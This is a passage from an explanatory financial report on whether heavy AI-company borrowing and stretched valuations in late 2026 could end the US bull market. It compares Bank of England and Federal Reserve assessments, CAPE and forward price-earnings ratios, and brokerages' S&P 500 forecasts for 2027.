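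The Bank saw hedge funds' efforts to reduce their borrowing as one of the amplifiers, according to Morningstar's report. It had warned in July that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026), a law firm's summary. On 10 November, before the worst week, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden called the selling of AI shares orderly and said that lower prices for AI companies' shares and debt were not necessarily a cause for concern, according to 新浪网's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026), a report from the news service 财闻 on a Chinese web portal.

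Even after the fall, the Bank of England thought that shares looked expensive on some measures and that their prices depended heavily on technology companies earning the expected AI profits, according to now財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), which carried a report from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

The Fed's report covers similar topics, but its data end on 28 October, so it doesn't show how markets held up in November. On that date, corporate bond spreads were still below their long-run median. Hedge funds' leverage was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

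| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other debt sold in 2026 | More than $305 billion by hyperscalers, for the full year | More than $680 billion for advanced computing, by October |
| Share of investment-grade bond sales | About 8% | About 31%, excluding financial companies |
| Debts and other commitments | Slightly more than $4 trillion | More than $3 trillion of commitments, plus debt |

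The two shares differ because they measure different things. The Bank of England compares hyperscalers' bonds with investment-grade bond sales worldwide, while the Fed counts a wider group of AI borrowers and leaves banks and insurers out of the total.

The two central banks' estimates of commitments are similar. The Bank of England's $4 trillion includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the debt of the seven largest AI companies to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Adding the $3 trillion of commitments gives at least $3.8 trillion, although the two central banks probably didn't count exactly the same companies.

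Barr also said that hidden debts can make a fall worse. Investors who can't tell who will bear the losses may sell everything that could be affected, which hurts sound borrowers as well as weak ones. An example would be Oracle's trouble spreading to Alphabet for no good reason, which had not happened by early December.

In the Fed's survey of market professionals, the share who named AI as a risk to the financial system rose from 50% in the spring to 87% in the autumn. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 23 people took the autumn survey, 20 of whom named AI, and the risk was in the news every day.

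### The case against a joint collapse

Margin lenders almost never lose money when share prices fall. When the investor with a $10,000 loan gets a margin call, the shares are worth $13,333 and would have to fall another 25% before they were worth less than the loan. The broker can usually sell them long before that, so the customer takes the loss. Heavy losses on margin accounts therefore don't normally force lenders to stop lending to AI companies.

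Lenders have less protection when they lend to hedge funds. A fund that borrows $3 for every $1 of its own loses all its own money if its holdings fall by 25%. Several of Situational Awareness's largest holdings fell further than that in July, so its lenders depended on selling in time. In 2021, banks were too slow to sell the holdings of another concentrated fund, Archegos, and together lost more than $10 billion.

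Some of the same banks lend to both markets. JPMorgan financed Situational Awareness and helped arrange the $38 billion of loans for Oracle's sites. A large loss on one kind of loan could make a bank less willing to offer the other, and this may be the most direct link between margin lending and AI debt. However, the Fed found banks' capital close to record levels. Its estimate of the largest US banks' AI exposure reached nearly $1 trillion only because it included utilities and private credit funds.

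Yardeni QuickTakes' *Bubble, Bubble, Toil & Trouble*, a commentary from an investment research firm, argues from recent history that bubbles can burst without causing a financial disaster or a recession. Margin debt fell sharply in 2022, and the bear market ended fairly quickly. The commentary predicts that future bubbles will end in buying opportunities too.

Its figures date from autumn 2025, before AI companies sold most of the debt at issue. Losses in 2022 also fell mainly on people who owned shares and cryptocurrencies, and an owner whose investment halves doesn't have to repay anyone. In 2026, loans with fixed repayment dates finance a larger part of the boom. The telecoms crash is therefore a better guide. It partly supports the optimists, since the 2001 US recession was mild and the country had no banking crisis.

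But the S&P 500 still lost 49% in that crash, and 25% in 2022, so shareholders can lose heavily when a bubble bursts even if the financial system stays sound. The argument about well-secured lenders is therefore a good answer to people who expect another 2008, but a weak one to NOWnews, which warned only that the bull market could end.

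## Whether profits and valuations point to the end of the bull market

Margin debt and bond spreads measure borrowing, but share prices depend on how much companies earn and how much investors will pay for those earnings. The bull market would end if the S&P 500 closed at about 6,256, which could happen if profits fell or if investors paid less for the same profits.

In late 2026 profits were growing very fast, and shares had become cheaper relative to forecast profits. Most Wall Street strategists therefore expected the bull market to continue. The pessimists' main reply was that such profits would not last.

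### Two ratios that disagreed

The two usual measures of how expensive shares are differ in which profits they use:

forward price-earnings ratio = share price ÷ profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months

cyclically adjusted ratio (CAPE) = share price ÷ average profit per share over the past ten years, after inflation

The economist Robert Shiller popularised the CAPE. It averages ten years of profits so that one very good or bad year doesn't distort the result.

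In early July 2026 the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio was 20.51 and its CAPE was about 41, according to 金融界, which relayed a MarketWatch article. The CAPE was about twice as high because analysts expected companies to earn about twice as much in the next year as they had in an average year of the past decade.

The forward ratio had been 22.4 a year earlier. It fell because forecast profits rose by about 31% while the index rose 20%. It fell again in the autumn. By 5 November it was 17.7, the lowest in three years, because forecasts had risen 34% since the start of the year and share prices only 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7, Below Its 10-Year Average* (2026).

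| | Forward ratio | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2026 | 20.5 | about 41 |
| 5 November | 17.7 | – |
| 27 November | about 17 | roughly 38 to 40 |
| For comparison | 19.1 (10-year average), 17.6 (15-year average) | about 17 (long-run average), 44 (December 1999) |

The figures for 27 November are estimates. The forward ratio is the index divided by analysts' expected 2027 earnings of $427.70 a share, a FactSet figure from MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). The CAPE estimate adjusts July's value of 41 for a slightly lower index and for the strong profits that have since entered the ten-year average.

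A ratio of 17.7 was below the average of the past ten years but almost exactly at the average of the past 15, so shares were cheap only compared with a decade of high valuations. 24/7 Wall St. went too far in saying that anyone who called the market expensive was using stale maths.

The CAPE is almost useless for timing the market. It has been above its long-run average for nearly all of the past 35 years, and an investor who stayed out of shares for that reason would have missed most of the gains.

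### The argument that profits are inflated

Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis, analysts at the British investment bank Panmure Liberum, think both ratios make shares look cheaper than they are, because profits are in a bubble as well as prices. They calculated that growth in profits per share was 1.8 standard deviations above its long-term trend, which is unusual but not extreme. When they adjusted profits to a more normal path, the CAPE rose from 41 to 67.6, higher than at the peak of any earlier US bubble.

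A building boom probably inflates profits for a while. Suppose a chipmaker spends $10 to make a chip and sells it to a cloud company for $40. The chipmaker books a $30 profit at once. The cloud company spreads the $40 over the four years it expects to use the chip, so it records a $10 cost in the first year. Together the two companies report $20 more profit that year, before the chip has earned anything from customers. In each of the next three years, the cloud company records another $10 cost, and the chipmaker has no new profit to offset it unless it sells more chips.

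The new profits outweigh the old costs only as long as spending on chips keeps growing quickly. Klement also expects hyperscalers' profit growth to return to normal as they turn from businesses that needed few physical assets into owners of huge data centres.

Peter Berezin, chief strategist at BCA Research, makes a similar case about boom-and-bust industries such as shipping, airlines and semiconductors. Their shares often look cheapest just before profits collapse. If a chipmaker's shares cost $170 and it expects to earn $10 a share, they trade at 17 times expected profits. If profits fall back to $5 a share, the same price is 34 times profits. Banks and housebuilders looked cheap in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Chipmakers' shares cost about 17 times expected profits in late October 2026, so their low ratio is not very reassuring.

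The figure of 67.6 is much less convincing than the reasoning behind it, because it depends heavily on what counts as normal. The next table shows this with simpler numbers. S&P 500 companies earned about $118 a share in 2016 and, according to FactSet, about $367 in 2026. The last column divides the index's close on 4 December by the profits companies would have earned on each trend.

| Assumed yearly growth since 2016 | Trend profit in 2026 | Actual profit above trend | Index ÷ trend profit |
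|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $192 | 91% | 38 |
| 7% | $232 | 58% | 31 |
| 9% | $279 | 31% | 26 |
| 11% | $335 | 10% | 22 |
| 12% (actual growth) | $367 | 0% | 20 |

Changing the assumed trend by a few percentage points is enough to make the market look wildly overpriced rather than fairly ordinary. The starting year also matters, because profits in 2016 were weak after a slump in oil prices, and a trend that starts there is rather low.

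Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, found that S&P 500 profits have grown about 7% a year since 1985, while analysts predicted about 13% (Lichtenberg 2026, *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*). This makes 7% a reasonable choice for the trend rate. Compared with that trend, 2026's profits look far too high to treat as permanent.

But the CAPE already averages ten years of profits to deal with this problem. Replacing a single year's profit of $367 with the trend figure of $232 would raise the ratio only from 41 to about 44. A ratio of 67.6 requires a ten-year average 39% lower, which means treating most of the past decade's profits as abnormal, including those from before the AI boom. Even if Klement and Reis are right that 2026's profits are unsustainable, the market may be far less expensive than 67.6 suggests.

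### What companies earned

With 90.8% of S&P 500 companies having reported, third-quarter profits were on track to be 28.9% higher than a year earlier, according to *S&P 500 Q3 Earnings On Track For +28.9% Growth* (Prior, 2026). On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

Nvidia's revenue is strong evidence that companies were still buying chips in large quantities, but weaker evidence that the boom can last. About 93% of the revenue came from data centres, and pessimists doubt the buyers' returns on those data centres. Nvidia was also about to miss the deadline for its full quarterly report, so investors had some reason to wait for the filing.

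Third-quarter results showed one sign of weakness. Companies beat analysts' estimates by only 2.7%, compared with an average of 7.5% over the past five years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). This was the narrowest margin in about four years. It could mean businesses were starting to struggle, but analysts had also raised their estimates so much that they were harder to beat.

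Optimists point out that profit growth was spreading beyond the largest technology companies. For the fourth quarter, analysts expected profits to rise 23.6% at the "Magnificent Seven", the group that includes Nvidia and the biggest hyperscalers, and 30.6% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500’s Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026) noted that profits at the 493 had not grown faster than those at the seven since late 2022.

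Profit growth at the other 493 companies offers only limited reassurance, because they include chipmakers such as Broadcom and AMD. 葛 (2026) reported in *美银看好标普明年底升至7800点* that Bank of America found technology, media, telecoms and energy companies accounted for 90% of the increase in S&P 500 profit forecasts during 2026. Much of the growth outside the Magnificent Seven therefore came from their suppliers and from high oil prices.

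Share prices give the optimists a little more support. In *Stock market correction?*, Ma (2026) quotes Gaurav Mallik of Modera Wealth Management, who called the November fall a "garden variety correction" in which investors were moving from technology into industrial and financial companies. Yardeni (2026) reports in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD* that all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 rose during the rebound in the last week of November. Investors who expected a general slump in profits would have had little reason to buy industrial companies and banks. Still, the technology sector and the Magnificent Seven accounted for almost half of the index's expected profits, so gains elsewhere could reduce the effect of a large fall in technology shares but probably not offset it.

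### Forecasts and what had happened to them

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast for the S&P 500 | By 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Berezin, BCA Research | Around 1 July | A fall of 30% to 50% once profits turn | Untested, since profits were still rising |
| Capital Economics | 10 September | 8,250 at the end of 2026, 6,500 at the end of 2027 | The first needed a 13% rise in December; the firm's November forecast implied about the same level for 2027 |
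| Joachim Klement, Panmure Liberum | 5 October | 5,000 at the end of 2027 | Current, but it had replaced a forecast of 8,300 |
| Ed Yardeni, Yardeni Research | 7 November | 7,900 at the end of 2026 | Needed an 8% rise in December |
| Eleven brokerages | By 1 December | 8,200 to 9,000 at the end of 2027 | Current |

Both bullish and bearish forecasts for the end of 2026 had fared badly. Capital Economics expected a final surge before the crash. In October several brokerages still expected the S&P 500 to finish the year at 8,000 or more, according to Reuters' *Panmure Liberum forecasts S&P 500 falling to 5,000* (2026). Yardeni kept the 7,900 target after the early November losses. *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) described those losses as a buying opportunity in an "earnings-led bull market". The index closed at 7,297 on 4 December.

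James Reilly, an economist at Capital Economics, based the September forecast on several signs of a late-stage bubble, including a high CAPE, profit forecasts as optimistic as those at the dotcom peak, and a large number of new share sales (Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*). Reilly's colleague Vicky Redwood argued on 6 November that AI companies' revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify their investment. Redwood expected that investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10% in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

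The firm's 2027 forecast of 6,500 would have meant a bear market if the index had first reached 8,250, as the firm predicted. From October's actual record, a drop to 6,500 would be 17%, so by the usual definition the bull market would survive unless the index went lower on the way.

In mid-September, Joachim Klement still expected the S&P 500 to be at 8,300 at the end of 2027. Three weeks later he had cut his forecast to 5,000, which is 36% below the October record. 卞 (2026) reports in *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？* that he did so because hyperscalers had almost run out of free cash flow and borrowing was becoming too expensive for them. Both trends were real, but neither was new enough in September to explain such a large change by itself.

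Klement admitted in October that he might be early. He advised clients to wait to sell until the index fell below its average of the past 200 trading days. It did so in November, and Young (2026) reports in *UK stocks are "best hiding place" as AI bubble nears burst* that he and Reis then adopted a "fully defensive position". The rule protects investors from selling years too soon, but the index had already lost about 8% by the time the rule signalled a sale.

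**Bill Dudley**, former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expects the bubble to burst before the end of 2027. His main argument, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, is that growth depends on the increase in investment rather than its level. Redwood's figures illustrate this. Hyperscalers' spending doubled to about $800 billion in 2026, an increase of $400 billion. If it reaches $1 trillion in 2027, the increase would be only $200 billion, and their suppliers' sales would grow by 25% instead of 100%. Dudley expects suppliers' profit margins to shrink at the same time because they will no longer be able to charge as much.

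Dudley doubts that hyperscalers can earn the $2 trillion or more a year he thinks they need. Higher interest rates and the growing supply of new shares would add to the pressure. He also recalls that the investor Jeremy Grantham was right about the dotcom bubble but years too early, and lost a third of the money his firm managed while he waited.

Optimists accept much of this. Most expect AI investment to grow more slowly. Steve Chiavarone of the fund manager Federated Hermes, who forecasts 10,000 for the end of 2027, thinks a modest cut in investment would help by letting cash flows catch up. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how abruptly investment will slow and how much of the slowdown share prices already reflect.

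The average target of the 11 brokerages was 8,591, according to Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026). A wider Reuters poll of 42 strategists, analysts and investment managers gave a median of 8,150, as reported in 中财网's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026). Each target combines a forecast of profits with a view of what investors will pay for them. The profit figures in the next table are from Ro's *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (2026), except Deutsche Bank's, which is from EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026).

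| | Index | Profit per share that year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | $367 | 19.9 |
| Bank of America, end of 2027 | 7,800 | $420 | 18.6 |
| JPMorgan | 8,200 | $430 | 19.1 |
| Citi | 8,300 | $415 | 20.0 |
| Société Générale | 8,500 | $400 | 21.3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8,700 | $420 | 20.7 |
| Deutsche Bank | 9,000 | $430 | 20.9 |

Bank of America's and JPMorgan's targets depend only on higher profits, and allow for investors paying slightly less for each dollar of profit. Société Générale expects the lowest profits of the six, so its high target depends on investors paying more for each dollar of profit once the Federal Reserve stops raising rates. Deutsche Bank is optimistic about shares, but its credit team advises clients to hold less debt than usual from chipmakers, neoclouds and data centres.

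Over the past 25 years, analysts have overestimated the next year's S&P 500 profits by an average of 5.9%, according to MarketWatch. If their $427.70 forecast for 2027 is too high by the same percentage, profits will be about $404, still 10% more than in 2026. An ordinary forecasting error would therefore not end the bull market, but a fall in profits might, and Lamont and Berezin are warning about that larger risk.

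The bull market could end without a fall in profits. If profits stayed at $367 a share, the index would fall to 6,256 if investors paid 17 times profits instead of 19.9, a 14% drop in the ratio. The forward ratio had already fallen by about 20% between the start of 2026 and early November, but this did no lasting damage to share prices because forecast profits were rising even faster. Without that growth, a smaller fall in the ratio would be enough to end the bull market.

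### How often a correction becomes a bear market

Most corrections do not turn into bear markets. The broker Charles Schwab counted 24 corrections in the S&P 500 from November 1974 to 2020, five of which became bear markets. Three more corrections followed by the end of 2025, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and only the 2022 correction became a bear market. That makes six out of 27, or 22%.

The share depends a good deal on how one counts:

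- Five of the 27 corrections ended before the index had lost 11%. Among those at least as deep as November's 11.6%, six out of 22 became bear markets, or 27%.
- Five others stopped between 19% and 20%. If a bear market meant a fall of 19%, the share would be 11 out of 27, or 41%.
- Schwab's count begins just after a bad period, in which four bear markets started between 1961 and 1973. Going back to the 1950s raises the share to more than a quarter.

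A sensible starting estimate is a roughly one-in-four chance that a correction like November's ends the bull market. An investor might raise that estimate because shares were expensive by the CAPE ratio and AI companies were borrowing heavily, or lower it because profits were growing at almost 30%.

The economy also matters, because four of the six bear markets since 1974 came with recessions. Those four began in 1980, 2000, 2007 and 2020, and the exceptions were 1987 and 2022. Most forecasters expected the US economy to keep growing in 2027, but employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. The government also lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000, as Yardeni reported on 5 December. Aditya Bhave, who leads US economic research at Bank of America, now considers a sharp drop in AI investment the biggest risk to the economy, ahead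 of the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. He thinks such a drop could cause a recession, but probably not before the second half of 2027.
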